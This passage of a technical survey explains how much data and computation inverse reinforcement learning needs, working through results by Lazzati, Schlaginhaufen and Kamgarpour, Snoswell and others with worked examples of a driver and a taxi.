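The exploration phase can require much more data. In a linear environment, it takes on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes. Without linearity, testing arbitrary rewards takes on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε², and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. For the 24,000-state town, that is almost 5 trillion episodes, ignoring constants. An analyst with an accurate map could skip this phase and plan directly.

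Linearity is a strong assumption. Any finite problem is linear if each state-action pair has its own feature, so the result is useful only if a small number of features, d, is enough. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that the model is too restrictive for many real applications, and they did not test the algorithm in experiments.

### What the new target gives up

A positive threshold accepts rewards under which the expert is not quite optimal. If the estimated scores are all within ε of the true ones, a threshold of ε accepts the whole feasible set and some rewards whose true score is as high as 2ε. A lower threshold accepts fewer wrong rewards but may reject the expert's own reward.

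A reward with a low score can still lead to bad plans, because the score limits only the expert's loss under the candidate reward and doesn't limit the planner's loss under the true reward. At a toll weight of 0.9, the score is only 0.2, but a planner using this weight takes the central route, which the driver never takes. If the driver's true toll weight is 40, the central route has a penalty of 101, compared with 23 for the outer route.

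The score also depends only on how the expert's behaviour compares with the best alternative. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of a person who likes muffins slightly more than cake, hates vegetable soup, and always eats the muffin. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup scores 0.01. Swapping the rewards for cake and soup gives the same score, even though soup now has the highest reward. The feasible set has the same weakness, since nobody observed the person choosing between cake and soup.

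Scores for different rewards are comparable only if the rewards have the same scale. Dividing all three of the driver's weights by 100 divides the score by 100, and a reward of zero everywhere always scores zero. The analyst also has to supply the candidate rewards, because CATY-IRL does not search for them.

Finally, the method requires the ability to explore. With a fixed data set, the score has the same problem as the feasible set, because the recordings never show where untried actions lead. Lazzati and colleagues define a best and a worst possible score given the actions in the data. Estimating the transitions for these scores takes on the order of H⁴·log(1/δ)·(S + log(1/δ))/(ε²·d_min) trajectories in problems small enough to list every state. Here d_min is the smallest probability with which the recorded policy reaches any of the covered combinations of state, action and step, so rare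 states again determine how much data the analyst needs.

### Smoothness in continuous state spaces

When the state is a continuous quantity such as speed, no dataset can include every value. Guarantees for this case assume that nearby states behave similarly, so that a sample at 50 km/h also provides information about 51 km/h.

Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, consider a single state variable between −1 and 1 and a finite number of actions. They write the transition probabilities as a weighted sum of products of standard functions, such as sines and cosines. If the transitions are smooth enough, k functions capture them with little error, and the learner has to estimate only k² coefficients for each action. It does this by drawing random starting states, sampling one transition from each, and averaging.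 To estimate each coefficient to within ε/k, it needs

n = (8k²/ε²) · ln(2k²/δ)

transitions per action. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 140,000 with 5 functions and 660,000 with 10. In tests with random polynomial transitions, the estimates reached the required accuracy with fewer samples than this.

A linear programme then searches for a reward under which the expert's action is better than the others by a margin at each point of a finite grid. This advantage changes gradually between grid points, so it stays positive everywhere if the grid is fine enough. As in Komanduru and Honorio's earlier work on finite problems, the number of samples grows as the available margin shrinks.

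Smoothness removes the need to visit every state only when learning the transitions. Dexter and colleagues assume that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly, so their bound does not count demonstrations. The same assumption removes S from the bound in linear environments.

In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) allow continuous actions too. They also cover the case where the learner has only a finite set of expert trajectories and a generative model. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. They assume that small changes in the state or action cause proportionally small changes in the cost and in the distribution of next states, and that weighted sums of chosen functions can approximate both the cost and the value function.

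The expert is optimal only if one inequality holds at every state and action. Kamoutsi and colleagues impose it only at N randomly drawn points. Because the number of weights to choose is limited, a solution that satisfies the inequality at enough random points will, with high probability, violate it at only a small fraction of the rest. Smoothness keeps these violations small, because any point where the inequality fails is close to one where it holds.

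The expert is nearly optimal under the resulting cost function, as it is under a reward with a low compatibility score. If the inequalities hold to within ε, the expert's total is within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of the best possible, or 11ε at γ = 0.9. An added normalisation excludes constant cost functions, which a compatibility test would accept.

Both approaches need much more data as variables are added. The number of random points that Kamoutsi and colleagues need grows roughly as (1/ε) raised to the total number of state and action variables. For a car with four state variables and two controls, halving the error multiplies the number of points by 64. In Dexter and colleagues' method, using five functions for each of four variables gives 625 combined functions, and the number of transitions required by the formula above rises from 140,000 to more than 5 billion.

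Dexter and colleagues show that the growth is much slower if the state splits into small groups of variables that evolve independently. The work then grows in proportion to the number of groups and exponentially only in the size of the largest group. A fuel gauge that falls at about the same rate on every road might form its own group. But the time of day and the driver's position could not be in separate groups if rush-hour traffic slows some roads more than others. Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest drawing the random points mainly from the states and actions the expert uses, which might scale better, but they leave this to future work.

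### Averaging the compatible rewards

Another way to handle unvisited states is to choose a reward that needs no information about them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* recommends the centroid, or average, of a bounded part of the feasible set. The choice of bounds matters because limiting each reward to between −1 and 1 leaves more compatible rewards for some expert policies than for others. The paper instead limits the value function and the advantage of each action, which gives every deterministic policy an equal volume of compatible rewards.

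For an optimal, deterministic expert, the rescaled centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visits and 0 to every other action there. In all other states, every action has the same reward, 1/A. The analyst therefore only has to see each visited state once, and the coverage calculation gives the number of trajectories needed. If the driver's trips reach 1,000 of the 24,000 states, and the rarest of these appears on 0.1% of trips, about 9,900 trips recover the centroid exactly with 95% confidence, regardless of how many states the driver never visits.

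This saving does not extend to noisy experts. For an entropy-regularised expert, the centroid is the logarithm of the probability of each action, but the result assumes that the expert visits every state. The number of trajectories that suffices is

16·ln²(4SA/δ) / (p·ε²·π_min)

where π_min is a lower limit on the probability of any action. With 1,000 states, four actions, p = 0.001, δ = 0.05, π_min = 0.1 and a permitted error of 0.5, that is about 100 million.

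The centroid is easy to estimate because it adds little to the recordings. In the driver's town, it rewards the turns along the outer route but doesn't show whether the driver took them because of distance, tolls or traffic. The simulations in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* show the same pattern on a 10-by-10 grid. The expert moved right for a few cells and stopped. The learner then had to plan in a grid where the arrow actions worked in reverse. Using the centroid, it repeated the expert's actions as far as possible, much like a policy designed to reproduce how often the expert took each action in each state. If the expert had moved right to reach something valuable, the centroid would not have identified it.

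## Faster rates when the expert's choices are noisy

How often a noisy expert chooses the worse option depends on how much reward that choice loses, so demonstrations can determine the size of the reward's weights as well as their signs. Recent work shows that the squared error in these weights can fall as fast as 1/N.

### What lapses reveal

Suppose the driver makes a single choice per trip, between two routes, and the better route's reward is higher by a gap g. An entropy-regularised driver with a temperature of 1 takes the better route with probability

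p = 1/(1 + e^(−g))

so g = ln(p/(1 − p)). The analyst can estimate p from the share of recorded trips on the better route and then calculate g.

Over N trips, that share has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. A small error in p becomes an error 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in g, so for large N the variance of the estimated gap is

1/(N·p(1 − p))

Setting this equal to 0.1² gives the number of trips for a standard error of 0.1:

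| Reward gap | Trips on the better route | Trips for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 3 | 95% | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2 million |

When lapses are rare, they provide nearly all the information. Only about 100 trips take the worse route, both among the 15,000 trips at a gap of 5 and among the 2.2 million at a gap of 10.

An expert can also be too random. At a temperature λ, the variance becomes λ²/(N·p(1 − p)), where p depends on g/λ. For a gap of 1, the analyst needs about 22,000 trips if λ is 0.1 and 40,000 if λ is 10. The analyst needs the fewest trips, about 230, when λ is 0.42 and the driver takes the better route about 92% of the time. These figures assume that the analyst knows λ.

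### Two objectives for fitting the reward

With longer trips and several features, the analyst needs a general way to fit the reward. One is the entropy-regularised min-max objective:

minimise over r: max_π [ V_r(π) + λ·Ent(π) ] − V̂_r

V_r(π) is again the average total reward of policy π under the candidate reward r. Ent(π) is the average total entropy of the policy's choices along a trajectory, and V̂_r is the average total reward of the recorded trajectories. Without the entropy term, the objective would be the (non)compatibility score of Lazzati and colleagues, minimised over the candidate rewards. In 2023 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that, given the expert's exact behaviour, the minimisers are the candidate rewards under which the expert is optimal. If there are none, minimising the objective gives a reward under which the expert falls least short of optimal. The well-known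 methods maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning and generative adversarial imitation learning both build on this objective.

The other objective is the likelihood of the recorded choices. Each candidate reward r has a unique entropy-regularised policy π_r, and the analyst looks for the reward that minimises

−(1/N) × the sum of ln π_r(a|s) over all recorded choices

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is an older form of this idea. As Gammelli and colleagues explain, it looks for the highest-entropy distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's feature expectations. The solution gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(w·φ), where φ lists its feature totals and w the weights. A normalising constant, the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The analyst finds the weights by maximising the likelihood of the recordings. The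 slope of the average log-likelihood in each weight is the recorded average of that feature minus the model's average, so the two averages are equal at the maximum, where the slope is zero.

In 2026 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour worked out when the min-max and likelihood objectives agree. For every trajectory and every reward,

min-max loss + luck = λ × negative log-likelihood

The luck term is the luck of the starting state plus the sum, over the trajectory's moves, of how much better the next state was than the average for the action taken. Luck averages to zero over infinitely many trajectories, so the two objectives select the same rewards. With finitely many trajectories, they are guaranteed to agree if the expert's choices are the only source of randomness.

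Suppose a taxi driver's attempts to reach the airport fail half the time on average. If more than half happen to succeed in the recordings, the min-max objective counts the extra arrivals as evidence that the driver likes the airport. The likelihood uses only the driver's decisions to set off, so the extra arrivals don't affect it.

The objectives also coincide, whatever the transitions, when each candidate reward has the form λ ln π(a|s) for some candidate policy π. Every state then has a value of zero, so random transitions cannot make the objectives differ. Behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss is therefore a special case of min-max inverse reinforcement learning, in which the analyst restricts the policies directly rather than through a short list of reward features.

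### The 2026 theorem

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's main result concerns the min-max objective with a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. N is the number of whole, independent trajectories. The learner knows the transition probabilities, and states and actions may be continuous.

Let ŵ be the weights fitted to the recordings and w* the weights that infinitely many recordings would give. If the expert fits the model, w* is the expert's own weights. Otherwise, it is the best fit available in the class. Ignoring constants, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

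(ŵ − w*)ᵀ J (ŵ − w*) ≤ d*·ln(1/δ)/N + B²·ln²(1/δ)/(κN²)

Here J is a matrix that measures curvature, κ is its smallest eigenvalue, d* is the effective dimension, and B is an upper bound on the size of a trajectory's feature totals.

The curvature matrix J contains the second derivatives of the min-max loss at w*. It shows how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from w*, and can be written as

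J = (1/λ) × the sum over time steps of E[AAᵀ]

where A lists how much the chosen action changes the expected future total of each feature, compared with the policy's average choice. The average is over trajectories of the policy fitted with weights w*. In the two-route example, with one feature that is 1 for the better route and 0 for the other, J is p(1 − p)/λ. It is largest when the driver takes each route half the time and close to zero when the driver almost never lapses.

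Some combinations of weights may have no curvature. For example, if every toll road in town is congested and every free road is clear, no one can separate the toll weight from the traffic weight by observing a driver's choices. The theorem assumes that no such combinations exist, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that if some do, the proof still works for the remaining combinations.

The effective dimension compares the noise in the recordings with the curvature:

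d* = trace(ΣJ⁻¹)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature totals across the expert's trajectories. In the two-route example, Σ is p(1 − p), so d* is simply λ. More generally, d* equals λd if the expert fits the model and neither the starting state nor the transitions are random. Random transitions make it larger, but it never exceeds B²/κ.

The same theorem bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's distribution of trajectories and the learned one. This divergence is the average of ln(P_expert/P_learned) over the expert's trajectories, where P is the probability of the trajectory. The learned policy's divergence exceeds that of the best policy in the class by at most 1/λ times the bound on the weights, again up to constants.

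For large N, if the expert fits the model and only its choices are random, the expected divergence is about d/(2N). With the driver's three weights, 150 trips give a divergence of about 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of this size keeps the learned policy's probability of any set of trips within about 7 percentage points of the driver's. The d/(2N) estimate is a large-sample average, not a 95% guarantee, but it doesn't depend on the number of junctions.

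### Why the error falls as 1/N

Earlier guarantees for the excess loss fell only as 1/√N. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour include their own 2023 result and Syed and Schapire's 2007 result among these, and say that the bounds also grow with the square of the task's length. Reducing the bound on the divergence to a tenth takes 100 times as many trajectories at a rate of 1/√N, but ten times as many at a rate of 1/N.

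The min-max loss depends on the recordings only through the average feature totals. If these averages are off by e, the loss at weights w is off by w·e. In the older argument, w can be anywhere in the permitted range. Since e is about 1/√N in size, the excess loss is too.

The new argument uses curvature to show that the fitted weights are close to w*. Moving the weights a distance x from w* raises the true loss by about x² times the curvature, while the error in the averages can lower the measured loss by at most x times e. The fitted weights are therefore at most a distance of about e divided by the curvature from w*, which is of order 1/√N because e is. The excess loss is at most this distance times e, so it is at most of order 1/N.

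For this to work, the curvature must not disappear between w* and the fitted weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that it changes by at most a factor of about 2.7 when the weights move by λ/B_A, where B_A bounds how much the choices in one trajectory can change its feature totals. We can take B_A to be 2B for deterministic transitions and 2HB in general, where H is the number of time steps. The last step uses Bernstein's inequality, which, unlike Hoeffding's, accounts for the variance of the feature totals.

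The fitted weights are sure to stay close enough to w* only when N is large. The threshold is of the order

B_A·ln(1/δ)/(λκ) × the larger of B_A·d*/λ and B

Another version of the theorem has no threshold but multiplies each bound by a factor that depends on the largest weights allowed. In the two-route example with weights up to 5 and a temperature of 1, the factor is about 10 for the divergence and 100 for the squared error in the weights.

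### How the fast rate can hide a large constant

At a temperature of 1, the effective dimension in the two-route example is 1 for every gap. The leading term of the bound is therefore the same for a driver who is indifferent between the routes and one who takes the better route 99.3% of the time. But in the table, the second driver's gap takes nearly 40 times as many trips to estimate.

The difference comes from the weighting by J. With 400 trips, the average weighted squared error is 1/400 for both drivers. Dividing by the curvature and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.1 for the indifferent driver, whose curvature is 0.25, and 0.6 for the consistent driver, whose curvature is 0.0066. This weighting is reasonable for imitation, because estimates of 4.4 and 5.6 both predict that the consistent driver will take the better route about 99% of the time. It is less reassuring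 if the analyst wants to use the reward elsewhere, for example to predict what toll on the better route would make the driver switch.

Even the standard error of 0.6 understates the uncertainty. The analyst would expect fewer than three lapses in 400 trips, and there is a 7% chance of seeing none, in which case the estimated gap is the largest value the analyst allows. The theorem does not cover a sample this small for the consistent driver. With the constants from its proof and δ = 0.05, it requires about 11,000 trips for that driver and about 300 for the indifferent one.

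Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound. For large enough N, every method has a weighted squared error of at least cλd/N with probability at least one half for some expert. Such an expert exists in any region around any chosen weights, however small, so knowing the weights roughly in advance doesn't improve the rate. The proof again uses Fano's inequality, with at least 8^d candidate experts packed into a small region.

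This lower bound assumes that the expert fits the model and that the data can identify all the weights. It matches the upper bound's rate, apart from logarithmic factors, when the starting state and transitions are deterministic. But c is about 0.00014, so the lower bound is roughly 7,000 times smaller than the large-sample average of λd/N.

### What the rate means for performance

The theorem's 1/N rate is for the divergence and the squared error in the weights. The error itself still falls as 1/√N.

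The loss in performance usually falls as 1/√N too. If the true reward is in the class, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound this loss by a term of order 1/√N plus λ times the difference between the largest and smallest possible entropy. The second term reflects the randomness the method adds to the learned policy. Reducing λ in proportion to 1/√N keeps this term from dominating, and setting λ to zero gives ordinary feature matching. Foster and colleagues obtain a loss closer to 1/N when the expert's own choices cause little variation in the total reward.

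When actions are continuous, cloning errors can compound exponentially. A reward-based learner that knows the transitions also avoids this problem, provided that the true reward is in the class and the recordings give a good estimate of its average total.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains no experiments, and its main theorem covers only linear rewards. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves a fast rate in expert trajectories for adversarial imitation learning with more general rewards, and it does not require the expert to be deterministic. Its guarantee applies to a regularised imitation objective, in which regularising the reward provides the curvature.

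### Estimating the policy first

A different approach estimates the probability that the expert takes each action, then calculates a reward from those probabilities. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, by Denis Belomestny and three co-authors, analyses this approach for a single long recording. The method fits a policy by penalised maximum likelihood, multiplies the policy's logarithm by λ, and converts the result into the canonical reward, which is the compatible reward with the smallest average square.

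N here is the number of recorded moves, which depend on one another. The guarantee accounts for this with the mixing time τ, roughly the number of moves after which the expert's position no longer depends on where it started. If the policy class can represent the expert, the average squared error in the canonical reward is at most of the order

λ²·D·τ/N

apart from logarithmic factors, where D measures the size of the policy class. If τ is 50, a recording of 10,000 moves is worth about 200 independent ones. The theorem requires every candidate policy to give every action a probability of at least some α > 0. The bound grows only with powers of ln(1/α), because the average counts an error in a rare action's reward in proportion to how often the expert takes it. As with the weighting by J, a small average error can therefore coexist with a large error in the reward for a lapse.

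Belomestny and colleagues also cover experts whose policy has no fixed number of parameters. They assume that the long-run value of each action is a smooth function of k continuous state variables, and fit the policy with sparse neural networks that grow with the data. The average squared error in the reward then falls as

(λ²·A·τ/N)^(2s/(k + 2s))

apart from logarithmic factors and constants, where s is the degree of smoothness. For a car with four state variables, halving the error takes 64 times as many moves if s = 1 (a bounded slope) and 16 times as many if s = 2 (a slope that also changes gradually). With a fixed number of parameters, it would take four times as many. They prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so no method can avoid this growth in general. That proof fixes the shaping part of the reward in advance and assumes that every action can lead to any region of the state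 space in one step.

These rates assume that the learner can calculate the canonical reward exactly, which requires knowing the transition probabilities and the expert's long-run distribution of states. Belomestny and colleagues also give a version that estimates both from a second, independent recording of the same length. This version approximates the transitions with a finite set of functions, such as splines, and solves the resulting equations step by step as the data arrive. One term in its error bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9, and another constant can grow quickly as the analyst adds functions. The reward can therefore be estimated from recordings alone, but the bound is unlikely to help in choosing N.

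*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces the problem to standard supervised learning. Its method, GenPQR, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Fix the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy. For example, the analyst might know that doing nothing always has a reward of zero.
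3. Treat the log-probabilities, minus the fixed averages, as a reward, and use repeated regressions to estimate the long-run value of each action if the reference policy takes over afterwards.
4. Subtract the reference policy's average value in each state and add back the fixed average reward.

Suppose the taxi driver chooses the airport 80% of the time from either rank, and the analyst sets the reward for staying put to zero. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the method gives a reward of 13.86 for moving to the airport and −13.86 for leaving it. If the driver is really paid 1.54 for each hour at the airport, these rewards are wrong, even though they reproduce the driver's choice probabilities. The error comes from the assumption in step 2, not from the classifier or the regressions. It is harmless if the analyst only wants to compare policies in the same environment, because the log-probabilities from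 step 1 are enough for that.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error in the recovered reward, as a root mean square over the expert's states and actions, is at most of the order

(√C/(1 − γ)) × [ b + √(d_Q/N) + √(d_π/(p_min·N)) ]

N is the number of recorded transitions. d_π and d_Q measure the complexity of the classifier and the regression model, and b is the error that remains if the regression model cannot represent the values it has to learn. The factor C is large if the expert rarely takes the reference policy's actions or rarely visits the states those actions lead to. The squared error falls as 1/N until b dominates.

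This bound is larger when the expert is nearly deterministic, because p_min, the smallest probability of any action, is then close to zero. In the two-route example, 1/p_min is about 150 at a gap of 5.

In a simulated environment, GenPQR was more accurate than DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns from the transitions that follow one reference action. With 200 trajectories in which this action was rare, the mean squared error was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 1,000 trajectories, the errors were 0.76 and 1.48. A rate of 1/N would have reduced GenPQR's error from 0.91 to about 0.18, so most of the error at these sample sizes probably came from another source, perhaps the neural networks' limited fit.

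### Random transitions and the open question

When transitions are random, the min-max objective can need many more demonstrations than the likelihood. Suppose the taxi driver decides once whether to set off for the airport, and only a fraction q of attempts succeed. The driver's temperature is 1, and the unknown weight is the reward for being at the airport in the next hour. If that weight is zero, the driver sets off half the time.

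The likelihood estimates the weight from the share of attempts, while the min-max objective estimates it from the share of arrivals, which also depends on chance in whether each attempt succeeds. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, the effective dimension for the min-max objective is 2/q − 1. With q = 1 this is 1, and the two methods are equally accurate. With q = 0.5 it is 3, so a standard error of 0.1 takes 4,800 recordings with the min-max objective and 1,600 with the likelihood. With q = 0.1, the min-max objective requires 19 times as many recordings as the likelihood.

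The likelihood therefore seems the better choice, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a guarantee for it. If the expert fits the model, the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions of trajectories differ, falls as d/N up to logarithmic factors. This holds for every N, even with random transitions. But the guarantee assumes the learner has found the weights with the highest likelihood, which may be hard.

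The min-max loss is always convex, meaning that between any two sets of weights, it never rises above the higher of its values at those two points. A method that keeps moving downhill therefore cannot get stuck above the minimum. With random transitions, the negative log-likelihood may not be convex, so a downhill search could get stuck. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, two actions, two time steps and a single recorded trajectory. The loss is 1.29 at the weights (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2), but 1.64 halfway between them.

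Learners often solve nonconvex problems well in practice, so the likelihood's nonconvexity does not prove that it is intractable. But under random transitions, nobody has found a method for this expert model that is guaranteed to be both statistically optimal and computationally tractable, even for problems small enough to list every state. GenPQR estimates the policy first, which avoids maximising a nonconvex likelihood over rewards. However, its error bound depends on the complexity of the policy, so it may need far more data than necessary when a complicated policy comes from a reward with only three weights.

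## Why the computation can become intractable

A search can miss the best reward when the likelihood is nonconvex, and even a search guaranteed to find it may take too long. In the standard loop, however, the number of trajectories has very little effect on the running time.

### What an extra trajectory costs

When the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the total work is roughly

N × H × d + (number of passes) × (work of planning once)

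The first term is the work of averaging the feature totals over the N recorded trajectories. The algorithm in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) does this before the loop starts and does not use the individual recordings again. Each later pass only compares the d recorded averages with those of the current policy.

Suppose the analyst has 10,000 trips of 20 moves each, and three features. Averaging the features takes about 600,000 additions. Planning 20 moves on the grid of 100 junctions and four directions takes about 8,000 updates per pass, or 1.6 million over 200 passes. Doubling the number of trips adds a one-time 600,000 additions. Adding the hour and the fuel level to the state increases the number of states to 24,000 and the planning work to 384 million updates, with the same trips.

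In Snoswell and colleagues' algorithm, an extra trajectory can slow down every pass if it is longer than all the others, because the algorithm plans up to the length of the longest trajectory. A neural-network reward has no fixed features to average, but if the problem is small enough to list every state, the analyst can count once how often the trajectories visit each state and action, and reuse the counts on every pass.

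Repeated planning is unnecessary if the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the expert's whole policy. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a single convex quadratic program can then find the weights. Its unknowns are the d weights, a value for each state, and a slack for each state and action, which lets an optimality condition fail, with a penalty. The road grid has at most 503 unknowns, which is a small problem for a standard solver. However, recorded trips rarely reveal the whole policy.

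### When each trajectory adds work

The averages can replace the recordings only if all the trajectories come from the same task. Trips to different destinations are different tasks, because the best turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going. Maximum margin planning, an early method by Nathan Ratliff and colleagues, gives each trajectory its own Markov decision process but uses the same reward weights for all of them. The algorithm then has to plan N times per pass. In many methods, trips to the same destination can share a plan, so the algorithm would need at most 100 plans per pass for the 100-junction town, however many trips the analyst recorded.

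Averaging also fails if the trips have different hidden purposes. Suppose some were commutes and others were school runs, with different rewards, and the recordings don't show which were which. Trying every way of sorting 50 trips into two groups would take 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, attempts. Practical methods usually alternate between sorting the trips by their scores under each current reward and refitting the rewards. If each trip's feature totals are already stored, scoring 10,000 trips under two rewards takes only 60,000 multiplications per pass.

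Splitting a single trip into subtasks is harder because a trip of 20 moves can be cut in 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) ways. Bernard Michini and colleagues developed a method to do this, but Arora and Doshi note that calculating its likelihood takes a lot of computation when trajectories are long or there are many states.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, scores a candidate reward by how probable it makes each recorded action. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q*/β), where Q* is the total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how random the choice of action is. Their sampler takes a random walk through the possible rewards and computes a new plan for each candidate to get Q*. With 10,000 candidates on the road grid, planning takes about 80 million updates, but looking up all 200,000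 recorded moves for each candidate takes 2 billion steps.

In this case the size of the data set determines the running time. A simple fix is to count how often each of the 400 combinations of junction and direction occurs, which reduces the lookups to 4 million. Counting doesn't help when states are continuous, because the same state rarely occurs twice, but even then doubling the number of trips only doubles the running time.

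### Summing over every possible trajectory

The computation required for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning can grow much faster. When transitions are deterministic, the partition function is the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible trajectories. With four actions and 50 steps, there are 4⁵⁰ action sequences, or about 10³⁰. A computer that evaluated a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years, regardless of how many trips were recorded.

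Brian Ziebart and three colleagues introduced the method in 2008, using dynamic programming to avoid listing the trajectories, and published a revised algorithm in 2010. Dynamic programming works here because all trajectories in the same state at the same time have the same possible continuations, so a program needs to add up those continuations only once.

Suppose the taxi driver earns 1 for each hour that begins at the airport and nothing for an hour that begins at the station. Let Z_t be the sum over all ways of spending the next t hours from a given rank. The program works backwards from the end of the shift:

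1. With no hours left, Z₀ is 1 at both ranks.
2. With one hour left, the driver can stay or move. At the station each choice contributes e⁰, so Z₁ is 2. At the airport each contributes e¹, so Z₁ is 5.44.
3. With two hours left, Z₂ at the station is 2 + 5.44 = 7.44. At the airport it is e times as large, or 20.2.

These sums also give the probability of each choice. A driver at the station with two hours left goes to the airport with probability 5.44/7.44, or 73%. Each extra hour adds four terms, so a 50-hour problem takes 200 terms, even though it has 10¹⁵ possible sequences. In the driver's town, 50 moves take 100 × 4 × 50 = 20,000 terms. A second pass, forwards from the starting point, calculates how often the model visits each state, which gives the feature averages to compare with the recordings.

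If an action can lead to any state, the computation per pass grows as S²AL, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and L is the length of the longest recording. Snoswell and colleagues' first version grew as S²AL² because it handled recordings of different lengths separately. They then added an artificial "finished" state to pad every recording to the same length, which removed one factor of L.

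They timed both versions on a laptop, on randomly generated grids of increasing size with 10 recorded trajectories for each. The running time grew slightly faster than S²A, which rises 16-fold when the side of a square grid doubles. Padding made the program about 10 times faster on a 4-by-4 grid and about 100 times faster on an 8-by-8 grid.

Real road networks need less computation than S²A implies because each turn leads to only one road segment. Snoswell and colleagues fitted the model to 13,551 taxi trips in Porto, on a map with 292,604 road segments and 594,933 possible turns. Training took about 8 hours on a 24-core machine. Evaluating a trained model took about 60 hours, probably because it required finding a separate route for each of the 19,359 trips in the training and test sets.

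### Where the dynamic program fails

If a trip has no limit on its number of moves and ends only when the driver reaches the destination, the sum includes arbitrarily long routes and can be infinite. Suppose distance is the only penalty, at 1 per block. On the 10-by-10 grid, each extra block multiplies the number of routes by about 3.8 but divides each route's weight by only 2.7, so the total weight grows with route length and the sum is infinite. At a penalty of 1.5 per block, each extra block divides the weight by 4.5, which outweighs the growth in the number of routes, so the sum is finite.

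In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) prove the general condition for the loss to be finite. They put the exponentials of the rewards in a matrix, leaving out the destination. The loss is finite if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1. This eigenvalue measures how fast the total weight of routes grows with each move. In their training runs, the loss jumped when rewards came close to zero, but they controlled this by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules.

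The algorithms published in 2008 and 2010 were another source of failure because they only approximate the model's averages, as Snoswell and colleagues show and Ziebart confirmed to them. On a 4-by-4 grid with random transitions and 50 recorded trajectories, they measured how far the learned policy's value fell below the best possible value, summed over all states. The average shortfall was 55 for their exact algorithm, 634 for the 2008 version and 597 for the 2010 version. On the Porto trips, the 2008 version predicted routes less well than choosing the shortest path.

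The recursion also works only if the reward depends on the current move alone. If the driver disliked passing the same junction twice, the state would have to include every junction visited so far, and the number of states for the town could grow from 100 to about 6 × 10³¹.

### Planning again on every pass

Dynamic programming also requires a list of states and known transitions. Without them, the learner has to find a good policy by trial and error on every pass. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can take exponentially many interactions with the environment. On some tasks, the usual methods need on the order of A^H interactions to bring the learner's shortfall from the expert below half the best possible total reward.

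The standard example is a tree in which every action leads to a new branch and only a few end points carry a reward. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million end points to search. Planning time is still polynomial in the number of states, as Arora and Doshi observe, but the number of states in the tree grows exponentially with the number of steps. The driver's town has only 100 junctions, so planning there is tractable even though there are about 10¹² sequences of 20 moves.

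Demonstrations can make this search much shorter because they show where the expert goes. Swamy and colleagues' simplest method works backwards from the last step. It places the learner in states the expert reached at that step and finds the best action there, then moves one step earlier, keeps the later choices fixed, and repeats. Each step is a choice among A actions, so the learner never has to search the whole tree. Each step takes at most on the order of H³A²/ε² interactions, apart from a logarithmic factor.

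The disadvantage is that small errors can add up to a loss of εH², as they can in behavioural cloning. For two actions, 100 steps and a permitted loss of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, ε has to be 0.001, and the leading term is about 4 × 10¹⁴ interactions over the whole run. That is impractical, but far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰ interactions that the usual loop needs in the worst case.

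The practical method FILTER starts some runs in states the expert visited and others at the normal starting point. With 25 demonstrations per task, it found good policies faster on four of five simulated tasks than the same method did when every run began at the normal starting point. But few real robots can start in the middle of a manoeuvre, so the method mostly suits simulators.

In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) avoid this requirement. They prove that the learner doesn't have to find the best policy for each candidate reward, as long as it does as well as the expert on average over all of them. It can therefore train on a mixture of its own experience and the expert's demonstrations. On a large simulated maze, earlier interactive methods, including FILTER, scored zero. FILTER had done well on such mazes in 2023, but Ren and colleagues explain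 that those results also relied on mixing in expert data, which the earlier paper did not mention. Their method HyPER, which learns a model of the environment and resets inside it, performed better than behavioural cloning.

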